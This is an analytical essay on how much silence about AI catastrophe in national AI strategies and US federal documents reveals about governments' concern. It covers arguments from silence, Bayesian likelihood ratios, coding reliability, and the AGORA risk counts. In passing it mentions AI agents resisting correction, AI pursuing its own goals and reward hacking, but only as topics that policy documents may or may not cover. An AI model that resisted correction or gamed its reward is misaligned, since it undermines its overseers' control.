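National AI strategies usually discuss dangers. Bucher and colleagues found that the European ones shared building blocks that included definitions, opportunities, threats, goals and measures. Their drafters wrote about discrimination, lost privacy, displaced workers and the fear of falling behind other countries. But these strategies all date from before March 2020, when few ministries had given any thought to AI catastrophe, so the drafters left it off the usual list of threats without withholding anything. A drafter who copies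 that list in 2026 will leave it out too.

Framing also varies between agencies of the same government. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 texts from the US government, technical organisations and the press. They found that risk and regulation dominated the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, while a 2024 State Department statement mentioned neither immediate threats nor future risks. They attribute much of the variation within government to the agencies' different mandates and structures. The difference between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that American diplomats thought AI was harmless while the President's staff did not.

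An omission is deliberate withholding only if somebody considered the danger and decided to leave it out because of the audience. A crossed-out paragraph with a margin note about investors would be evidence of this. An omission made out of habit leaves no such evidence, because nobody made a decision. The two can also be hard to separate in one person. An official who worries about AI-designed pathogens may still fill in the usual template without asking whether pathogens belong in it, and in that case the omission is not an attempt to hide the worry.

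### Catastrophic words without the concern

A government can also use the language of catastrophe without believing it, as when ministers endorse a declaration to please an ally. An agency may mention extinction because it has found that doing so increases its budget. Diplomats may copy a phrase from one summit declaration into the next out of habit, until its use is little evidence of what their governments believe.

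States may gain more from such language than goodwill or a budget. Scholars of international relations call it securitization when a political actor presents something as an existential threat and uses that to justify exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the threat is real. Governments can also use it to excuse authoritarian measures. An interior ministry that has wanted wider surveillance powers for years could cite AI catastrophe as a reason for them. Another government might invoke the danger mainly to justify keeping computer chips from a rival.

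Critics make a related charge against AI companies. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives advertise enormous future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and presents the companies as the only ones able to control what they have built. He contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that some AI executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them then stopped developing them.

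In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the May 2023 warning about the risk of extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. According to Kayser-Bril, a few seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Anyone who took the warning literally would probably want more than voluntary rules, so the speech is at least weak evidence that she was less worried than her words suggested. But she may have been worried and thought that voluntary rules were all she could get quickly.

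Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the critics' case in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, in which they found many bold claims with little support. They accuse prominent advocates of "strategic opportunism" that brings those advocates attention, political power and venture capital, and they think the existential-risk narrative harms the regulation of present-day AI.

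The critics are more persuasive about who benefits than about what anyone believes. Kayser-Bril cites no internal company documents, and he thinks executives more likely noticed the power of the story than agreed on a plan. An executive who sincerely feared extinction might also have signed a warning and kept building AI if they feared a careless competitor more.

One of Bareis and colleagues' own examples fits poorly with the charge that talk of catastrophe serves only AI companies. They describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill referred openly to catastrophe, and it would have imposed mandatory safety tests on AI models and legal liability on large companies. Language that served only those companies would probably not have led to such a bill. A company's motives for issuing a warning are also poor evidence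 of what the officials who repeat it believe. A minister may sincerely believe a warning that a chief executive issued cynically, or may repeat a scientist's sincere warning for cynical reasons.

### Which differences would refute hidden concern

The most serious objection to explaining silence by framing is that hidden concern can explain anything a government says. A reader can take a strategy that omits catastrophe as hiding fear, a minister's mention of it as revealing that fear by accident, and a minister's denial as more concealment. Because the explanation fits every possible text, no text can support it. The claim that talk of catastrophe serves industry has the same weakness when its defenders say that silence about catastrophe serves industry too.

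Someone who argues that a government is hiding its concern can answer the objection by saying in advance who must not hear about the danger, why, and where the concern should appear instead. For example, a government that keeps quiet to reassure investors has no reason to do so where there are no investors. These predictions differ from those of a rival explanation, such as that the government is unworried and signs declarations out of courtesy.

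| Setting | Worried, but quiet to reassure investors | Unworried, but polite to summit hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for companies | Does not mention catastrophe | Does not mention catastrophe |
| Summit declaration | Signs, and may press for stronger wording | Signs the hosts' wording |
| Confidential talks with an ally | Raises the danger unprompted | Discusses it if the ally does |
| Emergency planning | Prepares for a severe AI scenario | Has no such scenario, or copies an ally's |

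Published strategies and signed declarations, which outsiders can read most easily, would look almost the same under both explanations. The explanations are easier to tell apart in settings where the supposed motive for silence is absent.

Several findings would count against the investor explanation. The plainest would be that confidential advice and emergency plans, written over several years by people whose job was to raise grave dangers, mentioned catastrophe no more than the strategy did. How much that should lower confidence in the explanation depends on how likely a worried government was to mention catastrophe in those documents. It would be even more damaging if ministers warned investors about catastrophe while telling emergency planners that there was nothing to prepare for. And if the main investors began to demand safety guarantees before they put money in, and the government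 still said nothing about catastrophe to anyone, fear of scaring them off could no longer explain its silence.

Papers for different audiences can also differ because of their genre, and a comparison with another danger helps to rule that out. Suppose a government mentions major cyberattacks in eight out of ten security papers but only one out of ten business papers. If AI catastrophe shows the same pattern, the ordinary division of subjects between ministries is enough to explain it. But if six out of ten business papers discuss cyberattacks and none discuss AI catastrophe, although the security papers cover both equally, someone may be keeping the AI danger from business readers. Officials may instead think that companies can do something about cyberattacks but nothing about AI catastrophe.

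After several such failures, the defender may reply that the real discussion took place in a more secret file. This is sometimes reasonable, since George's analysts could not see confidential channels either, and the claim remains unresolved until someone opens the file. But if the defender adds that the worry in the file changed no decision, they have given up the claim that the government was concerned.

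## How much a silence can prove

The inference from a silent document to an unconcerned government has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the government were concerned about AI catastrophe, this document would mention it.
2. The document does not mention it.
3. So the government is not concerned.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A reader can check the second premise by reading the document, although searching for the word "catastrophe" isn't enough, because officials may have described the danger in other words. The first premise is much harder to check because it concerns what officials would have written if they had held different beliefs.

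Historians call this an argument from silence, which means inferring that a belief was not held or an event did not happen because the sources don't mention it. They have debated for more than a century when such an inference is sound.

### The conditions historians set

In *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), Gilbert Garraghan set two conditions for treating a writer's silence as evidence against an alleged fact. The writer must be someone who would certainly have known of the fact if it were true, and who would certainly have mentioned it. In *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), Langlois and Seignobos also required that the records survive, since a historian can conclude nothing from lost documents.

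Langlois and Seignobos thought that few cases met these conditions. One is when a writer set out to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. Tacitus, for example, tried to list the peoples of Germany, so they concluded that any people he left out did not exist at the time. By this standard, silence about AI catastrophe would mean much more in a national risk register than in a growth strategy.

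Their other case is a fact so striking that the author could not have described the subject without it. They argued that Gregory of Tours could not have written about the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, had there been any. This argument is not persuasive when an AI strategy omits extinction, because ministers do not write strategies alone and for no particular audience. If they did, the omission would be strong evidence, since it is hard to imagine a minister who expects AI to kill everyone writing twenty pages about AI and leaving that out.

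Garraghan's second condition assumes that a writer who suppressed the fact would suffer for it, for example by losing a reputation for honour or by helping an enemy. A ministry that wants foreign investment instead gains by leaving catastrophic risk out of its documents. Langlois and Seignobos also warned that silence about the secret acts of governments proves nothing, because the authorities prevent publication of those acts.

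Even well-placed people may not know what a historian would expect them to know. Garraghan gives the example of Augustine, who in about 405 had not heard of the orthodox Synod of Sardica, held some sixty years earlier, although he knew about the rival Arian council of the same period. An industry ministry may similarly not know what the intelligence agencies have told the Prime Minister. Modern strategies are more likely to survive than ancient manuscripts, but a minister's office can still cut a passage before publication, and a foreign reader may miss one that nobody has translated.

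### McGrew's three questions

Few documents of any period meet a standard of certainty. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a treatment based on probabilities, which Milstead explains and extends in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. Historians assume the event happened and estimate three probabilities: that the author noticed it, that an author who noticed it would record it, and that the record would survive and reach today's historians. Multiplying these gives roughly the probability that historians would have a record of the event if it happened.

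Milstead works through some examples that start from even odds that the event happened. If each of the three steps needed to produce a record has a probability of 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50 to 79 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60 per cent, because even if the event happened, there was only a 30 per cent chance of a record.

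The same questions apply to a growth strategy from a government that is concerned about AI catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drafters have a 0.8 chance of knowing about the concern and, if they know, a 0.5 chance of writing about it. Suppose also that the passage then has a 0.5 chance of surviving the minister's office and reaching the reader. The chance that the reader sees a mention is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.20, so the reader would find no mention in 80 per cent of such strategies, even though the government is concerned.

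Silence is even weaker evidence when it is reported second-hand. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that the Gospels of Luke and John were not yet authoritative when Papias, an early bishop, was writing, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias referred to them. This inference requires that both men would have noticed the relevant fact and recorded it, and that both men's work survived. Milstead assigns generous probabilities to these six steps, including 0.4 for each man's chance of recording the fact. Their product is 0.036, which raises an even chance that Cassels was right to only 51 per cent. Someone who relies on an international survey to conclude that a country's AI policies ignore catastrophe is in a similar position, because the survey's compilers may have overlooked a passage or thought it too minor to report.

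### Deriving the likelihood ratio

McGrew's three questions give the probability of silence from a concerned government. To tell how much the silence proves, a reader also needs the probability of silence from an unconcerned one. Let C stand for "the government is concerned", U for "the government is unconcerned" and S for "the document is silent". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

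P(U | S) = P(S | U) × P(U) / P(S)

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / P(S)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(S):

P(U | S) / P(C | S) = [P(S | U) / P(S | C)] × [P(U) / P(C)]

The left side is the odds, after reading the document, that the government is unconcerned, and the last bracket is the odds before reading it. The middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is if the government is unconcerned than if it is concerned. If the ratio is 1, the silence is no evidence either way.

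The table compares two documents for a reader who starts from even odds. All the probabilities of silence are invented.

| | Growth strategy | Report on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence if unconcerned | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Probability of silence if concerned | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 7 |
| Probability of no concern after silence | 54% | 87.5% |

An unconcerned government might still mention catastrophe in a growth strategy to please an ally, so its probability of silence is 0.95 rather than 1. It would mention catastrophe more often in a report on frontier risk, if only to dismiss the idea. The documents differ mainly in the second row. Silence is strong evidence only if almost nothing could have kept the concern out of the text. For a concerned government's risk report to be silent only one time in ten, each of McGrew's three steps must have a probability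 of about 0.965.

Archaeologists face the same contrast. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) considers a dig that has an 80% chance of detecting a trace of settlement if one is there, and a 10% chance of turning up a stray object from the period if nobody lived there. Finding nothing then favours the view that the site was empty by nearly 5 to 1. A surface walk might detect a trace only 20% of the time, so finding nothing would favour an empty site by only about 1.2 to 1, almost the same as the invented ratio for the growth strategy. Wallach also warns that an empty trench is evidence about that part of the site, and that extending the conclusion to the whole site takes a further argument. Inferring a whole government's beliefs from one ministry's silence also requires a further argument.

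The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false, though often close enough to the truth. Brewer writes in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that a fellow geologist credited the saying to Dugald Bell in 1895. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. Some of his colleagues thought the sea had once covered much of the country, and he replied that it would have left traces in innumerable places.

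### Mentions, and refusals to answer

In the growth strategy, a mention of catastrophe is much more informative than silence. A concerned government has a 20 per cent chance of including one, compared with 5 per cent for an unconcerned government. A mention is therefore four times as likely if the government is concerned, which raises the probability of concern from 50 to 80 per cent.

Silence shifts the probability less than a mention does because silence is more common. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should expect their estimate to stay there, on average, after reading the strategy; otherwise they should have changed it already. With these numbers, silence occurs 87.5 per cent of the time and shifts the probability by about 4 points, while a mention occurs 12.5 per cent of the time and shifts it by 30 points the other way. Weighted by how often they occur, the two shifts cancel out.

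In a report on frontier risk, a government with low concern is seven times as likely as a concerned one to leave out catastrophe (0.70 against 0.10), while a concerned government is only three times as likely to mention it (0.90 against 0.30). So a passing reference to catastrophe in a growth strategy may be better evidence of concern than a full chapter in a report on the subject. A researcher who gives every document one point for a mention and none for silence overlooks these differences.

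Silence can be evidence of concern if somebody has asked a direct question. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, gave 325 British participants short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. When the question was whether the reform had made the nation richer, participants took the silence as a sign that it had not. Their inference was stronger if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and if the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal in the imaginary country, rather than from a journalist in the street. A politician who knew the answer, wanted to say yes and could not safely lie probably stayed silent because the answer was no.

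Now suppose a minister who is courting investors is asked in parliament whether AI could kill millions of people. An unconcerned minister would be glad to say no. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an unconcerned minister would ignore the question one time in ten and a concerned one four times in ten. Ignoring it is then evidence of concern by a ratio of 4 to 1. Young and colleagues tested how people interpret silence, not how often they are right about real politicians, but the same reasoning applies to any speaker who would like to give a reassuring answer and is reluctant to lie. It does not apply to most AI strategies, because their drafters were not answering a question. A strategy that follows a public consultation is a partial exception if people asked about catastrophe and the ministry did not reply.

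### Ten silent strategies

Suppose one government publishes ten AI growth strategies for farming, health, banking and so on, and none mentions catastrophe. If the ten are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and 1.1875 (the unrounded ratio) to the tenth power is about 5.6. The probability of no concern then rises from 50 to 85 per cent, nearly as high as after one report on frontier risk that doesn't mention catastrophe.

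Independence here means that, for a given level of concern, silence in one strategy does not make silence in another more likely. If officials wrote the first strategy and reused its headings for the other nine industries, those nine would be silent whatever the government believed. Each would then have a ratio of 1, and the probability would stay at 54 per cent.

Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose each later strategy has a 0.9 chance of copying the previous one's choice of subjects and a 0.1 chance of starting afresh. After one silent strategy, the next is silent with probability 0.995 if the government is unconcerned (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95) and 0.98 if it is concerned (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.80), a ratio of 1.015. Nine such strategies and the original together give a ratio of 1.36, or a 58 per cent probability of no concern, which is weaker evidence than two independent silent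 strategies would provide.

Ten growth strategies could all omit catastrophic risk even if their drafters copied nothing from each other. A standing instruction to keep catastrophe out of papers for business would be enough, even if ten teams wrote them from scratch. An eleventh strategy of the same kind would then add no useful evidence. Added to one silent growth strategy, a silent report on frontier risk, written by other people for other readers, would provide far more evidence than the other nine growth strategies. The combined ratio would be 8.3, compared with 5.6 for ten silent growth strategies even if they were fully independent.

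### Where the probabilities could come from

The obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. The philosopher John Lange argued in 1966 that historians face a similar problem. An event may be the only one of its kind, so there may be no way to find out how often a historian would have heard of an event like it. Lange concluded that historians must go on relying on "their hunches". Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, argues that only an expert can judge whether an author "would have mentioned" something, and that nobody can put a number on that judgment.

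Duncan's example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does not bark on the night a racehorse disappears. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. The dog might instead have been asleep or drugged, but Watson and the police never raise these possibilities, apparently because Holmes made the inference. Readers can trust specialists in a country's politics in the same way. A specialist who writes that Tokyo "would have said so" may be right, but the reader should ask how many comparable documents the judgement is based on.

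National AI strategies are more common than the events that troubled Lange. Governments have published dozens, so researchers could estimate some of the probabilities by counting.

The most direct evidence would come from governments whose private views are known, for example from released records. If ten governments were known to be concerned and eight had published silent growth strategies, the estimated probability of silence under concern would be 0.80. With only ten cases, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If an unconcerned government has a 0.95 probability of silence, the ratio could be anywhere from just below 1 to 2.1, so the sample would not establish whether silence is evidence of concern or of its absence. Governments that release such records may also be more open in their strategies than other governments.

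A researcher could instead look at how often the same ministry mentions other dangers. For example, a country on a major fault line clearly worries about earthquakes. If its economic ministry mentions them in four of twenty growth strategies, that suggests a mention rate of about 0.20 for grave dangers in general. The rate for AI catastrophe could be higher, because it is closer to the subject of an AI strategy than earthquakes are to the subject of most growth strategies. It could also be lower, because officials may fear more ridicule for mentioning AI catastrophe than for mentioning earthquakes.

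A ministry's earlier and later texts can also help to interpret a silence. Brewer describes an argument by the geologist Robert Stern about when tectonic plates began to move. Rocks that record this movement survive from an earlier and a later period but not from the long stretch between, so Stern infers that the plates were fairly still then. By the same reasoning, if a ministry discussed catastrophe in its first and third AI strategies but not in its second, its usual template cannot explain the gap. But Brewer notes that something peculiar to the middle period may have destroyed the evidence. Similarly, a minister who disliked the subject could have kept it out of the second strategy.

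Researchers could also test how much a silence proves in documents where readers would expect catastrophic risk to come up. They could collect government reports on frontier AI and count how many discuss it. If almost all do, including those from governments that seem to have little concern, then a report that doesn't is very unusual and deserves an explanation, though the count would not show what the explanation is. The ministry may have limited the report to fraud and deepfakes, for example, in which case the title was misleading.

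### Varying the guesses

Someone who doubts the invented numbers can replace each of them with a range. The ranges below are also guesses, but they are wide.

| | Growth strategy | Report on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silence if unconcerned | 0.90 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Silence if concerned | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 to 1.67 | 1.67 to 18 |
| Probability of no concern, from even odds | 49% to 62.5% | 62.5% to 95% |

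Across the range of figures, silence in the growth strategy is weak evidence, and at one extreme it points slightly towards concern. Silence in the risk report always points towards low concern, although how strongly varies a great deal. The risk report's silence is therefore the stronger evidence of low concern, even if the exact figures are wrong.

The figure of 85 per cent for ten independent strategies is more sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities, because multiplication magnifies them. It assumes that a concerned government is silent with probability 0.80. If the probability of silence is instead 0.90, the probability of no concern after ten silent strategies falls to 63 per cent, and if it is 0.70, the result rises to 95 per cent.

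The 4 to 1 ratio for a mention is fragile for a different reason. It depends on how often unconcerned governments mention catastrophe anyway. If they do so in 1 per cent of growth strategies instead of 5, the ratio becomes 20 to 1. If they do so in 15 per cent, perhaps because a summit phrase has become fashionable, it falls to 1.3 to 1. Over the same range, the ratio for silence barely changes, from 1.24 to 1.06. Anyone who relies on a rare mention therefore needs to know where the phrase came from. Archaeologists are similarly cautious about a single potsherd from the wrong period, which Wallach says they often dismiss as a stray.

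The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who was already 80 per cent sure that a government was unconcerned would be 83 per cent sure after reading its silent growth strategy, and someone who started at 20 per cent would end at 23. Both may feel the strategy has confirmed what they thought, but they had nearly all their confidence before they read it.

Officials who have never heard of AI catastrophe and officials who have dismissed it will probably leave it out of a growth strategy about equally often. The likelihood ratio between ignorance and dismissal is therefore close to 1, so the omission is little help in telling the two groups apart. Reading more strategies that omit the risk will not help an envoy decide whether to brief officials on it or argue that they should take it seriously.

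Brewer argues that silence can be useful even where it is weak evidence. Geologists who provisionally treat missing rocks as a sign that plates were not moving have to ask which processes might have destroyed those rocks, and the answers can be useful whichever side is right. Similarly, a reader who provisionally treats the silence in New Zealand's AI strategy as a sign of low concern would then ask which template its drafters used and what they had heard from the security agencies. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not make the silence stronger evidence than its likelihood ratio allows. If it turned out that the drafters had known of serious official concern and had been free to write about it, 0.80 would be too high a probability of silence under concern, and the silence would be stronger evidence that the government was not worried.

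## How documents are coded and counted, and what the studies found

Researchers estimate how often governments leave catastrophe out of their AI documents by reading many of those documents and recording what each one contains. In content analysis, they follow stated rules so that others can repeat the work. The rules matter a lot when the subject is rare, because a slightly looser definition of a "mention" can double the count.

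### From a question to a count

To study how much governments talk about loss of control, a researcher has to give coders a more specific question. For example, coders could work out what share of national AI strategies published since 2023 contain at least one sentence describing AI systems that people cannot correct or stop.

The researcher then chooses a corpus, the set of documents to read. Much of the American work uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how screeners select the documents. They admit laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly and substantively with AI. They leave out older general laws, even those that bind AI companies, and texts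 that mention AI only in passing, for example in the "findings of Congress", the part of an American bill in which legislators explain why they want it.

Coders must also choose a unit, the piece of text that gets one set of codes, such as a sentence, a section or a whole document. AGORA's staff divide large laws that are mostly about other subjects, such as the annual defence authorisation act, into a separate item for each AI provision. If one such law had thirty AI provisions and one dealt with loss of control, the topic would appear in about 3 per cent of the provisions but 100 per cent of the laws.

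A codebook defines each code and gives examples. The AGORA codebook has 77 codes, covering risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives and areas of application. Its code for harm to physical health or safety includes death, injury and a shorter lifespan, and the sample passage is about a device that detects gastrointestinal lesions. The definition doesn't distinguish one death from a million, so a count of this code is of little use for studying catastrophe.

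AGORA's annotators read each item in full but code only its operative text, the part that creates duties, powers or programmes. They would not code a warning about extinction in a bill's findings if the operative text only ordered a report on computer chips. A second annotator then reviews the codes and discusses any disagreements with the first.

An agreement test measures reliability, or how consistently different coders give the same text the same code. The coders have to work separately, because one who sees a colleague's answers may go along with them. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two pairs of annotators with no members in common.

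Validation checks whether a code captures what it is meant to. Two coders could agree that every document containing the word "safety" discusses loss of control, and both would be wrong about a document that uses the word to refer to faulty brakes. To catch such errors, the researcher needs to compare the codes with an independent standard, such as a specialist's reading of a sample.

### Why 94 per cent agreement can be poor

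Suppose two coders read the same 100 documents and mark those that discuss loss of control. Each marks five, but only two documents are on both lists.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 2 | 3 |
| Coder A does not | 3 | 92 |

The two coders agree on 94 of 100 documents, but 92 of those are documents that neither marked. They agree on only two of the eight documents that at least one of them marked. A coder who marked nothing would agree with either of them on 95 documents.

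Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance. If both marked 5 per cent of the documents at random, they would both say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or 0.0025, and both say no to 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The lazy coder scores 0.

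Some statisticians think kappa scores are too low for rare codes. Arnold and colleagues used an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two coders above, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, and the score is 0.93. AGORA's AC1 was 0.83 overall and ranged from 0.43 to 1 for different codes. The overall score is respectable, but coders can get a high AC1 on a rare code while hardly ever agreeing on which documents contain it.

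A small test sample makes this worse. If 5 per cent of documents discuss a theme, a random sample of 21 has a 34 per cent chance of including none of them. The coders could then agree perfectly about the theme without ever having to recognise it.

Comparing totals doesn't help either. Both coders in the example would report that 5 per cent of the documents discuss loss of control, so a reader who saw only their totals would think they had found the same thing.

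### What each method can find

In a hypothetical 20,000-word strategy, officials warn in one 150-word paragraph that future AI agents may resist correction. The paragraph does not contain "catastrophe", "extinction" or "loss of control".

The dictionary method counts words from a fixed list and treats the count as a measure of a theme. It takes little effort and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it will miss a passage about an AI system resisting correction unless "correction" or "resist" is on the list. It also produces false hits. A search for "catastrophic" will pick up "catastrophic forgetting", the technical term for a neural network losing old skills as it learns new ones.

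A person who reads the whole strategy will probably notice and understand the paragraph. But hand coding is slow. By July 2024, AGORA's annotators had finished 168 documents and had another 278 in progress. Readers also miss things when they are tired, and they get little practice at recognizing a rare theme.

A topic model identifies groups of words that tend to occur together. Latent Dirichlet allocation, the most common version, treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics, and adjusts both until they fit the texts. The researcher usually chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterwards. The warning about AI agents takes up 0.75 per cent of the strategy it appears in. If five out of 31 strategies of that length had a similar paragraph, the warnings would make up 750 of 620,000 words, or 0.12 per cent. A model with three topics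 would almost certainly group them under whichever topic already included "risk" and "regulation".

Published topic models of AI policy are coarse. Researchers at George Mason University fitted one to AI documents from 38 countries and obtained five topics, one of which was data and governance. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, which combined a topic model with close reading, found six narratives in the policies of 33 countries. Models this coarse can't establish that the documents contain no warning about catastrophe. A finer model, or one fitted to single paragraphs, would have a better chance of isolating such a warning.

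Similarity scoring rates how close a text is to a chosen theme. Often the software converts passages into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It can therefore find a relevant paragraph that contains none of the expected words, but only if the strategy is scored one paragraph at a time, because a 150-word paragraph barely affects an average over the whole text. The method also scores only the themes that the researcher chose.

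A large language model can read a document with the codebook and assign the codes. It can recognise paraphrases, and it does not tire over hundreds of documents. But if it misapplies a code, it will probably do so in every document, and a second run will repeat the mistake. Researchers therefore need to compare its answers with careful human ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which covers AI incidents rather than policy, made this comparison for eight language models. Two reviewers classified the cases separately and then settled their differences, and their agreed answers became the standard for judging the models. One measure was a weighted kappa for ordered categories, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings.

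### The MIT and CSET mapping

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have applied this last method to the whole of AGORA. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues presented a pilot covering more than 950 documents. According to CSET, they had first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository published an update under the same title that extended the work to over 1,000 documents.

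Six documents were enough to compare the models in general, since each required a judgement on 24 risks, but too few to test a rare code. If 5.6 per cent of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, as the later count for federal documents suggests, there is a 71 per cent chance that none of six random documents mentions it.

The current rubric scores each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, and 2 if it mentions it in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. To score 3, which the researchers call good coverage, it must set out clear measures or procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The scale suits laws better than warnings, because a report that spent ten pages on how AI might escape control but proposed no measures would fit neither the 2 nor the 3.

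The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to over-attribute, flagging a risk in documents that merely contain language about governance. It also says that the corpus is mostly American, in English and proposed by government, so the results should not be taken to represent AI governance worldwide. The Initiative published the current version, which uses a snapshot of AGORA from 23 March 2026, before finishing a systematic validation.

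The code "governance failure" covers the risk that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI. It came out as one of the most common risks in the corpus, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative rejected that finding because the model had misapplied the category. A second-hand summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that broad phrases such as "risk management" triggered the error. This is a failure of validity, and testing whether two runs of the model agreed might not have revealed it.

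Over-attribution distorts the counts of rare themes far more than those of common ones. Suppose 25 out of 684 documents discuss AI pursuing its own goals, and the model finds all 25 but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. That adds 13 false mentions, for a total of 38. About a third of the model's mentions would be wrong, even though it coded 98 per cent of the documents correctly. If the model reported a theme in 332 documents with the same error rate, only about seven of those mentions would be false.

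### What 684 American documents mention

Hung and colleagues used these classifications in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026), which covers the 684 federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including bills that never became law. The paper mainly compares the attention that documents give to each economic sector with experts' views of how vulnerable that sector is, but it also includes counts for every risk.

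| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |

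Dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than unfair discrimination, which is surprising given how much responsible-AI language concerns fairness. The mix of documents may explain this, since 415 of the 684 mention national security.

Each of these codes also covers problems less serious than catastrophe. The code for cyberattacks and weapons includes AI that makes malware cheaper, so a bill about ransomware could qualify. The code for AI pursuing its own goals includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and this can be as trivial as cheating at a video game. The counts for these codes are therefore probably higher than the number of documents that discuss mass death or loss of control.

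Adding up the three rows closest to catastrophe would count a document more than once if it mentions two or three of these risks. If no document mentioned more than one, 273 documents would mention at least one. If every document that mentioned either of the two rarer risks also mentioned dangerous capabilities, the total would be 123. So between 60 and 82 per cent of the documents mention none of the three.

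About 94 per cent of US federal documents do not mention AI pursuing its own goals, even though the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. Finding almost nothing about AI escaping control in a set of Japanese or Singaporean documents is therefore weak evidence that such silence is an Asian trait. If Japan had exactly the American rate, a researcher who read 20 Japanese documents would still have a 32 per cent chance of finding no mention.

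Asian governments may mention catastrophic risk less often than Western ones. To establish that, a researcher would have to apply the same codebook to the same types of document from the same years in both regions, because a rate for Asia alone can't show whether the regions differ.

### Why a bill is not a strategy

The American counts are also a poor baseline for national strategies, which most studies of other countries use. A strategy is meant to cover everything a government wants to say about AI, while a bill may only create a training course for procurement officials. Because most of the 684 texts are narrow, the rate for almost every risk will be low, even if the government worries about all of those risks.

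AGORA also splits large laws into separate items, which lowers the rates further. A passage about dangerous AI in a defence act counts as one item, and each unrelated AI provision in the same act adds another item without a mention. Singapore's strategy, by contrast, is assessed for mentions of catastrophe as a single document.

Bills also differ in whose views they express. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, most documents in AGORA are "hard law" (binding obligations), and most cover the United States. But only 43 per cent of the hard-law documents are enacted, and 46 per cent are defunct. A member of Congress can introduce a bill about rogue AI that no cabinet member or agency supports. If the bill fails, it still adds one mention to the American total, although it is hardly an official document. In a country where the cabinet drafts nearly all legislation, a legislator with the same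 worry might produce no document for the coders to count.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that how much documents cover a risk may depend on how directly it fits established regulatory concepts. Privacy already has statutes, regulators and penalties, so a drafter can add a clause about AI to existing law. No equivalent body of law covers systems that resist being switched off, so a legislator who feared them might not know what to write.

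Hung and colleagues also note that their count gives a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive action, and that AGORA may be missing some national security documents because they are classified. Officials would be most likely to discuss mass harm in those documents.

Researchers at George Mason University ran into a similar problem when they compared countries with international organisations. The World Health Organization's AI documents are all about health, so the researchers argued that they should be compared with national strategies for AI in health. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison for an American defence provision would be another country's defence law.

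### Two maps of national strategies

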